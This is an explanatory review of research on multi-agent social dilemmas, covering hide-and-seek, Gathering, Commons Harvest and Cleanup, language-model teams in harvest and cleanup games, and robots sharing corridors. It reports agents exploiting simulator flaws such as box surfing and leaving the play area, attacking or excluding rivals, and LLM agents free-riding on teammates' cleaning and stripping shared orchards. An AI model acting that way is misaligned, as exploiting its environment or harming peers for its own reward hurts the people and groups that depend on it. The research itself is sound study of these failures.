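Agents can also learn to obstruct opponents without being given a weapon. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with realistic physics. Each team had one to three agents, and the play area contained walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could grab and move an object, or lock it in place so that only their own team could unlock it.

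Hiders earned 1 point per step if no seeker could see any of them and lost 1 point otherwise. Seekers received the opposite score. No agent earned points for touching an object. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers couldn't move and nobody scored, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

The teams went through six strategies, each a response to the one before:

- At first, seekers chased and hiders ran away.
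- After about 25 million games, hiders began to build shelters by moving boxes together and locking them.
- About 75 million games later, seekers learned to push a ramp against a shelter and climb over the wall.
- Within another 10 million games, hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before the seekers could move.
- By 380 million games, seekers had found that they could climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter. Baker and colleagues call this box surfing.
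- Hiders then learned to lock every box before building their shelter.

Both of the hiders' later defences take away something their opponents need. An office robot could do the same by shutting the door to the charging room. The lock in hide-and-seek was a building tool, and it obstructed the other team only because they couldn't undo it. A designer who checks a robot for dangerous equipment could therefore overlook ordinary abilities, such as moving furniture and closing doors, that it might use against a competitor.

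In hide-and-seek, however, one team's gain is always the other's loss, so it isn't a social dilemma. Each team is rewarded for making the other do badly. In Gathering, both players could do well, but some still learned to fight. Hide-and-seek is therefore better evidence of how inventively agents can obstruct each other once they are competing than of how competition arises.

In Baker and colleagues' default setup, a network with 1.6 million weights needed 132 million games, or 31.7 billion steps, to reach the stage where hiders lock the ramps away. That is nearly 800 times the training in Gathering. Runs that learned from much smaller batches of experience never reached that stage, and fewer of the strategies appeared when the layout of the world varied less. A robot could never practise this much in a real building, but the simulated games took only 34 hours.

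The agents also exploited flaws in the simulator. Box surfing worked because an agent could move itself without touching the ground, and some hiders left the play area behind a shield of boxes. Baker and colleagues had expected the ramp defence to be the last stage, so box surfing surprised them.

Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023), in *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, repeated the hide-and-seek experiment with agents that could also fly. They report similar strategies and name two: running and chasing, and building forts. This supports the early stages of the original result better than the later ones, in which hiders locked tools away.

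### Larger groups and permanent killing

Agents in larger groups have also learned to kill each other when competing for food, but some of this work is less controlled than the original experiment. *MAgent* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2017) presented software that can run up to a million agents on one machine, including a crowded version of Gathering in which agents can kill each other. The trained agents first rushed to the food, then tried to kill any agent that came close. The paper demonstrated this behaviour but did not measure attack rates at different levels of scarcity.

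Khan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable Centralized Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradients*, adapted the MAgent software for a survival game with limited food. They describe a kill both as earning a reward and as incurring a small penalty, so the game doesn't exactly repeat Gathering. If killing earned points, the agents had a reason to attack that they wouldn't have had in Gathering.

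*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger simulation without rewards, in which populations of more than 60,000 simple agents evolved. An agent that gathered enough resources could produce a slightly altered copy of itself, and one that ran short of them died. An attack permanently killed every agent in a block of nine squares in front of the attacker, which could then eat what its victims had been carrying.

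Predation evolved even though no score encouraged it. Agents that could see their surroundings became better at attacking than those that couldn't, and this happened more reliably in larger worlds. Attacking, like every other action, used a little energy and water. The result shows that fighting doesn't depend on the particular learning rule used in Gathering. But agents had more incentive to kill in this world, since a victim was a source of food as well as a competitor.

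### Rewards and training partners

Other experiments have found that having a weapon isn't enough to make agents use it on each other. In *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018) left the apples and the beam in Gathering unchanged, but varied how much of the other player's reward each agent received on top of its own. Agents that received none of it learned to defect, while those that received all of it learned to cooperate.

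*Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment* (2023) compared several versions of a game in which agents could attack each other. In two versions, agents learned to hold back when an opponent was in range. In another version, which gave agents no clear reason to compete, they didn't seek out opponents but almost always attacked any that came within reach. So agents may do harm even when they have little to gain from it, perhaps because their reward doesn't discourage it.

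Training partners can also affect how aggressive an agent becomes. Melting Pot is a set of games for testing how trained agents behave among unfamiliar partners. In its Territory games, players claim parts of a map for reward and can zap each other. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) describes how Melting Pot's designers produced aggressive opponents for one of these games. They gave some agents a strong incentive to zap and trained others alongside them without that incentive. The others also became fairly aggressive, though they still mainly tried to claim territory. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) used the same method to create an agent that often attacks other players and tries to take what they have claimed.

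Someone buying a cleaning robot couldn't tell from its reward alone whether it would attack other robots. Even with a reward that looks harmless, it may have learned to attack first if its manufacturer trained it in simulation among badly behaved robots. Training only among peaceful robots also has a drawback, because the 2021 designers expected agents that had forgotten how to defend themselves to do much worse against an aggressor.

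### What beam use leaves out

Later work also showed that counting shots can be a misleading way to measure aggression. In one version of the 2023 survival game, agents fired constantly when nobody was in range and almost stopped when an opponent appeared. They would seem aggressive by shot count alone, though they were avoiding harm.

An agent can also hit another with a shot for reasons other than greed. In *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, Gao and Ventresca (2026) trained agents in Harvest, a game in which the apples are a common-pool resource. They describe firing as a way to punish other agents, in which the shooter loses 1 point and the target loses 50, but they also measure aggressiveness by the number of shots. This count doesn't distinguish an agent that punishes overuse from one that wants the apples for itself. Beam use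 was a more reasonable measure of aggressiveness in the original Gathering, where the apples always grew back and there was no overuse to punish.

Players can also do poorly without attacking each other. Leibo and colleagues noted that even peaceful players may need to coordinate so that they don't both head for the same apple. Gallego (2026) tested this kind of coordination in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, using a version of Gathering with ten players. Language models wrote the players' programs and revised them after seeing the results. The group collected 1.29 apples per step with a simple hand-written program that always went to the nearest apple and never fired, and about 4.6 with the best programs from the language models.

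The models received either the average reward alone or the average reward plus measures such as equality and how long players stayed in the game. Those given the extra measures wrote programs that divided the map into territories and never attacked. Those given only the reward wrote combat routines that wasted moves, although the group's total was about the same or only slightly lower. All ten players ran the same program, and its score was their average, so attacking another player brought no advantage in the score. The peaceful programs therefore show that a group can do well by dividing the space, but not that self-interested agents would agree to do it.

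## Why do agents exhaust what they share or leave the cleaning to others?

Agents exhaust shared resources and neglect shared work because each agent's reward counts only part of what its actions do to the group. Suppose five robots share a rack of spare batteries. A robot that drains a battery gains 10 minutes of cleaning, but the wear later reduces the five robots' total cleaning time by 30 minutes. The robot's own share of that loss is 6 minutes, so it still gains 4 minutes overall, while the group loses 20. If only two robots shared the rack, each one's share would be 15 minutes, and draining the battery would leave the robot worse off. Likewise, if one of the five robots spends 10 minutes sweeping the corridor and this saves the group 30 minutes in total, the sweeper gets back only 6, so it does better by leaving the sweeping to others.

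In Gathering, apples always grew back, so greedy agents could fight over the supply but couldn't use it up. DeepMind researchers later built two games in which the supply depends on what the agents do. Agents can overuse it in Commons Harvest and have to maintain it in Cleanup.

### Commons Harvest

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) put 12 independent learners in an orchard. An empty spot is more likely to grow a new apple when more apples remain within two squares of it.

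| Apples left nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Never regrows |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 10% | 10 steps |

Once the agents have picked a patch bare, it stays bare until the game ends after 1,000 steps. The agents also have a beam, like the one in Gathering, that takes an agent it hits out of the game for 25 steps. Neither agent gains or loses points from a hit.

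An agent alone on a smaller map learned to pick apples at a sustainable rate. This suggests that the learning method can handle the regrowth rule, and that overpicking starts when agents have to share.

One agent's return says little about how a group is doing, so Perolat and colleagues defined four measures for the group:

- Efficiency is the total of all the agents' returns, divided by the number of steps.
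- Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. It is 1 when all agents earn the same, and 1/12 when one of the 12 earns everything.
- Sustainability is the average step at which agents collect their apples. Steady picking throughout a game gives about 500, and a much lower figure means that the apples ran out early.
- Peace is the average number of agents in play at each step, which is 12 if nobody tags anyone.

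If Rᵢ is the return of agent i and N is the number of agents, the formula for equality is

equality = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)

Training went through three phases, which Perolat and colleagues call naïvety, tragedy and maturity. The orchard stayed full for roughly the first 900 games. The agents started by wandering at random and eating whatever they came across, and efficiency was already close to its peak. With so many apples around, they gained nothing by tagging each other and soon stopped, so peace rose.

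Between about game 900 and game 1,500, the agents became so good at picking that they left the apples no time to recover. They headed straight for the densest patches, and at the worst point the orchard was bare about halfway through a game. The agents then collected, on average, less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.

In the third phase, the agents learned that when apples are scarce, tagging a rival leaves more for the attacker. They later tagged each other even when apples were more plentiful. Peace fell steadily, but efficiency and sustainability recovered and ended slightly above their starting levels.

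### How keeping others out protected the apples

Tagging helped the orchard because it kept some agents out. With fewer agents picking at once, the remaining apples had time to spread. Perolat and colleagues also trained agents without the tagging beam. Those agents often stripped the orchard before the game ended, and their final sustainability was considerably lower.

In another experiment, only one of the 12 agents could tag. It learned to stay in a small part of the map, drive the others away and harvest sustainably. The other agents stripped the rest of the map and collected fewer apples. Unlike them, the tagging agent had a reason to hold back, since an apple it left on the tree would probably still be there later. Economists make a similar argument for fencing off a shared pasture and giving it one owner.

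Exclusion also made the agents' shares of the apples less equal. Perolat and colleagues built maps with walled regions and let all 12 agents tag. Where each region had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to guard an entrance could take most of the apples for a long time. On a map where one region was richer than the others, the rest never caught up. When the regions had several entrances or no walls, the first agent to learn had no such advantage.

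This result suggests that peaceful agents may not look after what they share, but it is a weak argument for fighting. After thousands of games, the fighting agents collected only slightly more apples than agents that moved at random. The orchard recovered because fewer agents were picking, and an office could achieve that by buying fewer robots or limiting how often each one uses the battery rack. Exclusion also does little harm in the game, because a tagged agent comes back undamaged after 25 steps.

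The agents also had an incentive to tag more than was good for the group. Late in training, an agent earned more by tagging than by not tagging, no matter how many others tagged. The only stable outcome was therefore for all 12 to tag, but the group collected the most when only five did.

Designers who forbid robots from attacking each other but still reward each robot only for what it takes may get peaceful robots that use up the shared supply.

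### Cleanup and its Schelling diagram

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) introduced Cleanup, the experiment closest to shared cleaning. Five agents earn 1 point for each apple they eat in a field, which is watered by a river some distance away. At each step, more waste has a 50% chance of appearing in the river, until waste covers 40% of it. Apples grow more slowly as the river gets dirtier, and stop growing when waste reaches 40%. Each game starts with the river too dirty for apples to grow, so nobody can eat until somebody has cleaned. Cleaning earns no points, and an agent at the river can't pick apples.

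Agents rewarded only for the apples they ate themselves failed to reach a good outcome for the group. Hughes and colleagues say such games are hard because the agents have to learn to cooperate as a group, and because each has to connect what it does now with a result that comes much later. In Cleanup, the new apples also grow away from where the agent cleans, and other agents may eat most of them. Groups did keep the river clean when each agent lost points for earning more than the others. People can fail at the game too. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), groups of five people succeeded when they could tell each other apart, but not when they were anonymous.

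An agent cooperates in Commons Harvest by harvesting less, but in Cleanup it has to do extra work. Removing rivals is therefore unlikely to help the group in Cleanup, because an agent that has been removed can't clean.

A table of four payoffs is enough to identify a social dilemma between two players. For five players, Hughes and colleagues used a Schelling diagram, which plots what a cooperator and a defector each earn against the number of other agents that cooperate. The table below gives the points on such a graph for an invented example in which five robots each decide whether to help sweep the corridor. Each robot earns 0, 6, 9, 11, 12 or 13 points for the state of its own rooms when none, one, two, three, four or five robots sweep. A robot that sweeps loses 4 points.

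| Other robots that sweep | This robot sweeps | This robot shirks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 7 | 9 |
| 3 | 8 | 11 |
| 4 | 9 | 12 |

On the graph, the number of other sweepers runs along the bottom, and each of the two right-hand columns becomes a curve. The higher curve at any point shows the better choice for this robot. Greed appears at the right-hand end, where the other four sweep and a robot earns 12 by shirking but only 9 by sweeping. Fear would appear at the left-hand end, where no other robot sweeps, but it is absent here because a robot earns 2 by sweeping alone and 0 by shirking. Both curves rise from left to right, so each extra sweeper helps the other robots whether they sweep or not.

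The conditions for a social dilemma carry over from the two-player case, except the one about taking turns. All five robots do better if everyone sweeps (9 each) than if nobody does (0 each), and a robot that sweeps does better when the others sweep too (9) than when it sweeps alone (2). A social dilemma also requires greed or fear, and this one has greed.

The stable outcome in this example is for exactly one robot to sweep. That robot would lose 2 points by stopping, and each of the other four would lose 1 point by joining in. The sweeper earns 2 points and the others earn 6 each, for a total of 26, compared with 45 if all five swept.

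To measure the curves for Cleanup, Hughes and colleagues needed agents that would reliably cooperate or defect, so they took away some agents' ability to clean and gave the rest a small reward for the group's success. The diagram confirmed that Cleanup is a social dilemma. As long as some agents clean, an agent earns more by collecting apples than by cleaning, but if none clean, nobody earns anything.

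### Language models in the same games

An agent that starts with no knowledge may overpick because it hasn't learned how apples grow. Language models can read the rules, which makes it easier to separate ignorance from self-interest. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, October 2026) tested eight language models on new versions of both games: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and five open models.

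Most of the tests used teams of five copies of the same model. Each team played three episodes of each game. Each episode had a new map and new hidden rules, and consisted of five trials of up to 400 steps on that map. The instructions told each agent that only its own points counted. The agents couldn't talk to each other, but each could carry notes from one trial to the next.

In OpenCleanup, the agents had to discover which pairs of tools cleared which kinds of waste. Guo and colleagues measured how widely each team shared the work by its effective number of cleaners:

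effective number of cleaners = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + s₄² + s₅²)

Here s₁ to s₅ are the five agents' shares of the cleaning. The result is 5 if they all clean equally, about 1.5 if one agent does 80% and another does 20%, and 1 if one agent does everything.

This number fell over the five trials for every model except Qwen3.5-4B, whose agents were apparently still learning how the tools worked. A team might still do well after such a fall if it had specialist cleaners, so Guo and colleagues also counted how much waste each team cleared. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept cleaning a lot and their returns held up, which fits specialisation. Teams of GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned less in later trials and earned less, which fits free-riding.

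One GPT-6 Luna team shared the work unevenly. In its second trial, one agent ate 39 apples without entering the river and wrote in its notes, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting." A teammate cleared 49 squares of waste, spent 114 steps in or beside the river and ate nothing. Each agent saw only its own score, so the first had no direct sign of how its success had hurt the second's score.

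In OpenHarvest, the agents had to find out how much each colour and ripeness of apple was worth, but their instructions stated that a patch eaten bare would never grow back. Every team still exhausted the orchard before the end of each trial, so ignorance of this danger can't explain the depletion.

Claude's teams kept the orchard alive much longer than the other teams did. After the first trial, one Claude agent wrote itself the rule "Never take the last 3 of a patch." The orchard lasted longest in the second trial, but from the third trial on, almost all the Claude agents concluded that holding back wasn't worth it, because the other agents, which were copies of the same model, would strip the patches anyway.

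Claude's agents averaged 13.5 points in OpenHarvest, compared with 8.3 to 10.2 for the other models. Restraint explains only part of this gap. Dividing each model's points by its average points per apple gives about 16 apples for each Claude agent and about 14 for the others. Timing differed more, with Claude's agents eating 72% of their apples at the ripeness worth the most points, compared with 35% to 52% for the other models.

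Guo and colleagues also tested a mixed team, in which Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol each controlled one agent and three open models (Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash) controlled the others. In OpenCleanup, Claude did a growing share of the cleaning while DeepSeek and Qwen almost stopped. The mixed team ate more apples than any single-model team except Claude's. The models that cleaned least gained the most, while Claude earned far less than it had in a team of its own copies.

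In OpenHarvest, the mixed team that included Claude stripped the orchard as quickly as the other models' own teams had, and Claude's score fell to about the same level as the others'. Claude still waited for apples to reach their most valuable stage, but it stopped leaving them to regrow and wrote in one of its notes, "Apples held back mostly go to others."

The payoffs help explain why one cooperative agent could maintain the river but not the orchard. Guo and colleagues drew Schelling diagrams for both games by telling some GPT-6 Luna agents to care about the whole group and others to care only about their own score. In OpenCleanup, there was greed but no fear, as in the corridor example, so an agent surrounded by free-riders still earned more by cooperating than by joining them. In OpenHarvest, agents earned more by defecting no matter how many others cooperated. A lone cleaner gets to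 eat some of the apples it creates, but a lone agent that holds back from harvesting mostly leaves apples for its rivals.

Agents in OpenHarvest could also zap each other, which sent the target back to a starting point and froze it for 12 steps. Guo and colleagues don't report how often the models did this, but they give isolated examples. In one trial, two GPT-6 Sol agents had zapped a third agent three times in total within the first 40 steps. A Claude agent in a mixed team noted that zapping the greediest picker once or twice hadn't stopped it. These examples aren't enough to tell whether exclusion protected the apples as it did in Commons Harvest. With only three episodes per game, small differences between the models could be due to chance.

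### Do reasoning models free-ride more?

An earlier study, *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), found that language models trained to reason at length before answering were often worse at cooperating. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens, chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that didn't, and decided how many tokens to put into its group's pot. The game multiplied each pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among that group's members. If all seven agents were in the same group, each token an agent put in returned 1.6 tokens to the group but only about 0.23 to that agent.

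| Model | Type | Average contribution (out of 20) | Contributions of 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Traditional | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Traditional | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Traditional | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Traditional | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | Reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
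| o1-preview | Reasoning | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.4 | 69% |

People in the experiment behind the game contributed 18.3 tokens on average. The four traditional models became more cooperative over the rounds or stayed highly cooperative, while o1-mini's contributions eventually fell to zero. At low and medium effort, o3-mini kept contributing around 10 tokens whatever happened. The other two reasoning setups switched between cooperating and defecting. In their written explanations, the agents that increasingly defected cited the Nash equilibrium far more often than the cooperative ones did.

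The table doesn't show that reasoning itself causes free-riding. As o3-mini's reasoning effort rose, its average contribution rose too, although it also free-rode most at the highest setting. The traditional and reasoning models also differ in other parts of their training. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort each come from a single run, while the other figures each come from five.

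Among newer models, reasoning models aren't consistently more selfish than traditional ones. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models and reported cooperation rates in the Prisoner's Dilemma from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro about 56%. The company that made a model explained more of the variation than whether it was a reasoning model. Turning on reasoning in the same model made little difference: Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without it and 26.5% with it, and the rates for the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 were within a percentage point of each other. The rates for the strongest models are less certain because they played only one trial against each opponent. They also played only against fixed strategies, while the cheaper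 models played each other as well.

Reasoning may instead make models more responsive to the game and to their partner. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) compared older models with Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2. The newer reasoning models gave more weight to how their partner played. Unlike the non-reasoning models, they also cooperated every time in a game where cooperating was best for each player individually. Such a model could be a good partner in a group that cooperates but still do poorly as a partner among free-riders.

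Seeing more of the past can also reduce cooperation, with or without reasoning. In a public goods game in *The Memory Curse* (2026), the reward of the open model GPT-OSS-120B without reasoning fell from 1.43 when it could see one past round to 1.04 when it could see 80. When it reasoned first, its reward fell from 1.36 to 1.02.

*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) traced part of this effect to the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. The study compared seven families of small open models before and after that training. When agents could see 40 past rounds of a common-pool game, the raw models held back in 62% to 68% of their decisions, depending on the payoffs, and the fully trained ones in 20% to 26%. Across six games, lengthening the visible history from two rounds to 40 lowered cooperation by about 11 percentage points in the fully trained models and about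 1 point in the raw ones. The largest of these models had only about 8 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the strongest systems.

Even a model that cooperates when asked to may lose out if users choose models by their results. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for public goods and common-pool games, giving some selfish instructions and others that favoured the group. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever model and instructions had earned other users more. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and everyone ended up with little.

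Group size matters for the same reason as with the batteries. In Willis and colleagues' public goods game, the contributions double and all the players share the result equally. A player who contributes 1 token gets half of it back in a group of four, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. They also point to a real-world case in which automated programs competing to download training data for language models overloaded some small code-hosting websites and took them offline.

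## What happens when physical robots share floors and corridors?

Physical robots that share floors and corridors hinder each other mostly by getting in the way. There appears to be no documented case of a cleaning, delivery or warehouse robot that learned to damage another robot because that raised its own score. Simulated robots have learned to take priority over others, which delays the others but doesn't damage them.

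In August 2026, delivery robots got in each other's way and jammed a sidewalk in Chicago. *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026), from ABC7 Los Angeles, reported that a woman out for a run had filmed the cluster. Coco, the company that operated all the robots, blamed a deployment error that made several of them change route simultaneously as they left their station. The jam presumably delayed every robot in it.

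The lack of recorded attacks is only weak evidence that robots wouldn't attack each other. The agents in Gathering learned to use their beam because they had one and could practise for 40 million steps, and few working robots have a comparable tool or that much practice. People might also fail to recognise an attack. Staff who found a cleaner pinned behind a box would probably assume it was an accident. They would have to check the other robot's training to see whether it gained from the result.

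### Why an extra robot can lower the total

Robots can reduce each other's output even when they aren't competing. Suppose a robot alone on a floor cleans 10 rooms an hour, and each additional robot delays it enough that it cleans 1.5 fewer rooms an hour.

| Robots on the floor | Rooms cleaned by each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 17 |
| 3 | 7 | 21 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 22 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 |
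| 6 | 2.5 | 15 |

The fifth robot cleans 4 rooms but causes the other four robots to clean 6 fewer between them, so the total falls by 2. A contractor that owned the whole fleet would run only four robots. If each robot belonged to a different contractor and the office paid by the room, the fifth contractor would still earn money by sending its robot. Floor space is then a common-pool resource, like the orchard in Commons Harvest.

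Aina, Avinery and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Task Capable Active Matter*, studied this kind of crowding with a small group of physical robots in a tunnel 1.5 robot lengths wide. Each robot drove in, grabbed magnetic pellets at the far end and carried them back to a bin. Each time the group delivered another 300 grams, the researchers moved the pellets one robot length further away. The robots couldn't communicate, but they could tell whether they had hit a wall or another robot.

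The group tried three sets of rules, each in three trials of three hours:

- Under the active rule, every robot kept trying to dig until it had pellets.
- Under the reversal rule, a robot that bumped into another on its way to dig gave up and left the tunnel 80% of the time.
- Under the adaptive rule, each robot adjusted how often it entered the tunnel and how readily it gave up.

The robots dug up the least when they all kept trying, more with the reversal rule, and the most with the adaptive rule. The adaptive rule also cut the average share of time they spent in contact with each other from more than 15% to about 5%. Jams of three robots took much longer to clear than collisions between two, so keeping even one robot out of the tunnel could save a lot of time.

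The adaptive rule made a robot less willing to give up as the tunnel grew:

chance of giving up after a collision = 0.6 × √(1 / tunnel length)

The chance of turning back was 60% at the tunnel's starting length of 1 robot length, but only about 19% at 10 robot lengths, where turning back wasted a much longer trip. A robot also became more likely to enter the tunnel after a successful trip and less likely after a failed one. If it stayed out, it rested for a minute before deciding again. These adjustments were small in a short tunnel and larger in a long one, so robots that began with equal workloads gradually divided into busy and idle ones. The Gini coefficient for their number of trips was about 0.3, compared with 0.06 under the reversal rule.

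This experiment is good evidence that a group can gain when some of its members rest, but it doesn't show that self-interested robots would learn to rest. Aina and colleagues chose the form of the rule for the group's benefit, using earlier simulations and observations of fire ants. A robot rewarded only for its own pellets would lose reward by staying out while the others dug.

### Cleaners that learn the same habit

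An older simulation used cleaners that did learn from their own results. Sugiyama and Sugawara (2014), in *Method of Solving the Overlearning in Autonomous Strategy Learning*, put 20 cleaners on a grid of 101 by 101 squares. Each cleaner repeatedly used one of four strategies to choose where to go next. It could pick a random square, one of the five squares it expected to be dirtiest, a square far from the other cleaners, or, if there was enough dirt nearby, a dirty square in its own neighbourhood. Its reward was the dirt it collected per step travelled, and over time it came to prefer the strategy that had brought the most reward.

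On a map where dirt built up in a few separate blocks, cleaning improved for the first 54,000 steps and then got worse. By step 300,000 it was about 16% less efficient than at its peak. Nearly all the cleaners had settled on the two strategies that aim for the dirtiest squares, and they crowded into the same blocks. Cleaning did not decline this way on another map, where the dirtier squares formed a continuous area.

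Heading for the dirtiest squares works well when few other cleaners do it, but less well as more of them adopt it. To address this, Sugiyama and Sugawara had each cleaner compare its own recent average results with its longer-term average. If the recent average was lower for five checks in a row, the cleaner discarded what it had learned and started again. This prevented the decline and made the final efficiency 21.5% better than without the reset. The cleaners didn't need to communicate, though each knew where all the others were.

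The cleaners could not disable each other, so the study can't show whether they would have fought over the dirty blocks. It found that a reward for collecting dirt can lower the quality of cleaning even when the robots can't attack each other.

### One goes straight and one gives way

When two robots meet head-on, one has to move aside, and training may already have determined which one. Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025), in *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*, trained two simulated agents to cross a 64 by 64 grid. In one layout the agents faced each other, and in the other their paths crossed at right angles. Each agent received a reward for reaching the opposite side, a large penalty for colliding or leaving the grid on the wrong side, and a small penalty for each step. Each agent had its own deep Q-network, the same type of learner as in Gathering.

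The two agents had identical tasks but learned different behaviour. One went straight to its goal, while the other moved aside when they met head-on and waited for the first to pass when their paths crossed.

Reddi and Vinnicombe compare this to Hawk-Dove, a model of animal conflict that Maynard Smith and Price introduced in 1973. A hawk plays aggressively and a dove backs down. In the grid, a hawk goes straight and a dove avoids the other agent. An agent does best by going straight while the other avoids it, somewhat worse by avoiding, and far worse in a collision. The numbers below are invented but follow that order.

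| Reward for this agent | The other goes straight | The other avoids |
|---|---|---|
| This agent goes straight | −100 | 10 |
| This agent avoids | 8 | 8 |

An agent does best to avoid if the other goes straight, and to go straight if the other avoids. The two stable outcomes with fixed strategies are therefore those where one agent avoids and the other goes straight. As in Chicken, the temptation to go straight comes from greed, meaning the gain from exploiting an agent that avoids, and not from fear of being exploited.

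There is also a symmetric equilibrium, in which each agent goes straight about 2% of the time and otherwise avoids. Both options then earn 8 on average. But learning would probably upset this balance. If one agent happened to go straight slightly more often, the other would do better by always avoiding, and the first would then do better by always going straight. In the experiment, the agent that happened to find its goal first became the hawk, refining its path into a straight line while the other learned to go around it. Agents trained in the same way can therefore end up behaving differently, because a small lead for one changes what the other should learn.

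With the numbers above, the pair earns 18 when one agent gives way and 16 when both do, because a second detour only wastes time. The unequal outcome therefore isn't a failure to cooperate, and the game isn't a social dilemma in Leibo and colleagues' sense, which requires steady cooperation to earn more than taking turns at exploiting each other. A company that owned both robots would have little reason to care which one gave way, but if they belonged to two companies, one company's robot would make every detour.

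The word "aggressive" can also mislead, because the agent that goes straight gains nothing by damaging the other, and a collision would be far worse for it than a detour. Reddi and Vinnicombe don't report how many times they repeated the training, so it is hard to judge how reliably the roles emerge.

### Learning to keep right

*Asymmetric physics enables efficient learning in quadrupedal robot swarms* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a more even solution among four-legged robots. The researchers trained the robots in a shared simulation, then copied the learned controller unchanged onto six real machines. Each robot had one forward-facing depth camera and knew its own goal, but it had no map and could not communicate with the others. When robots met head-on, they consistently yielded to the right, although the training objective did not reward them for following each other or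 coordinating their turns.

Unlike the agents in the grid experiment, the robots all ran the same policy, so one couldn't become a permanent hawk while another became a permanent dove. Keeping right works for identical robots because when two meet head-on, they move to opposite sides of the corridor. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the habit reduces collisions and helps robots make progress in crowds. They don't explain why the robots kept right rather than left, and either would presumably have worked.

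Keeping right doesn't help in a gap only one robot wide. The real robots took turns there, slowing down or pausing to let others through. On a narrow bridge, two teams of three approached from opposite ends and swapped sides. Before entering a contested passage, the robots also tended to stop in open areas, where they were less likely to block anyone.

The policy worked fairly well in much larger simulated groups. All 128 robots got through a maze with intersecting paths, and in groups of up to 512, fewer than 3% failed. Some failed because they backed away suddenly when another robot came into view, then collided and tipped over. In a separate test with 96 robots leaving an enclosure, the crowds on either side trapped one robot between the two exits.

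Robots whose policy had trained alone could avoid obstacles, but fewer of them finished in the same crowded tests than robots whose policy had trained with others. Zhang and colleagues used a simplified physical model to calculate how each action should change, which let them improve speed and collision avoidance directly. Robots trained on the same reward with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that relies on trial and error, made more abrupt retreats and often failed to enter narrow gaps. Two manufacturers could therefore give their robots the same reward and still sell machines that behave quite differently.

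### Aggressive displays

Robots can settle which of them goes first by displaying aggression, without physical contact. Suppose two robots, each half a metre wide, meet in a doorway 0.8 metres wide. Only one can fit at a time, and if they run the same program, they may both wait or both push forward. In 2000, Richard Vaughan and colleagues proposed a contest modelled on animal displays. *Rage Amongst the Machines* (Zuluaga, 2005), a thesis Vaughan supervised, describes and extends the method. Each robot picks a level of aggression and signals it with its ordinary sensors and movements. The robot with the lower level backs away.

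Vaughan's team tried setting the level at random, by a fixed ranking of the robots, and by how much free space each robot could see. The robots completed more deliveries with the contest than without it, but none of the three methods did better than the others. A robot's rank has no bearing on which one should go through a particular door first. Most of the benefit came from having a rule to break the tie, whichever rule it was.

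Zuluaga looked for a better way to decide which robot should win. A robot that retreats wastes both the distance it has already covered and the drive back. In a 10-metre corridor, backing out after 2 metres wastes 4 metres of driving, while backing out after 8 metres wastes 16. Zuluaga therefore made a robot's aggression rise with the time it had spent in the narrow area. In simulations with six robots in an office, this did better than a random contest under some conditions, and it was also effective in a test with two real robots.

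The rule can still give priority to the wrong robot. If one robot meets a queue coming the other way, it is usually more efficient for the lone robot to retreat, but without communication it cannot tell that there is a queue.

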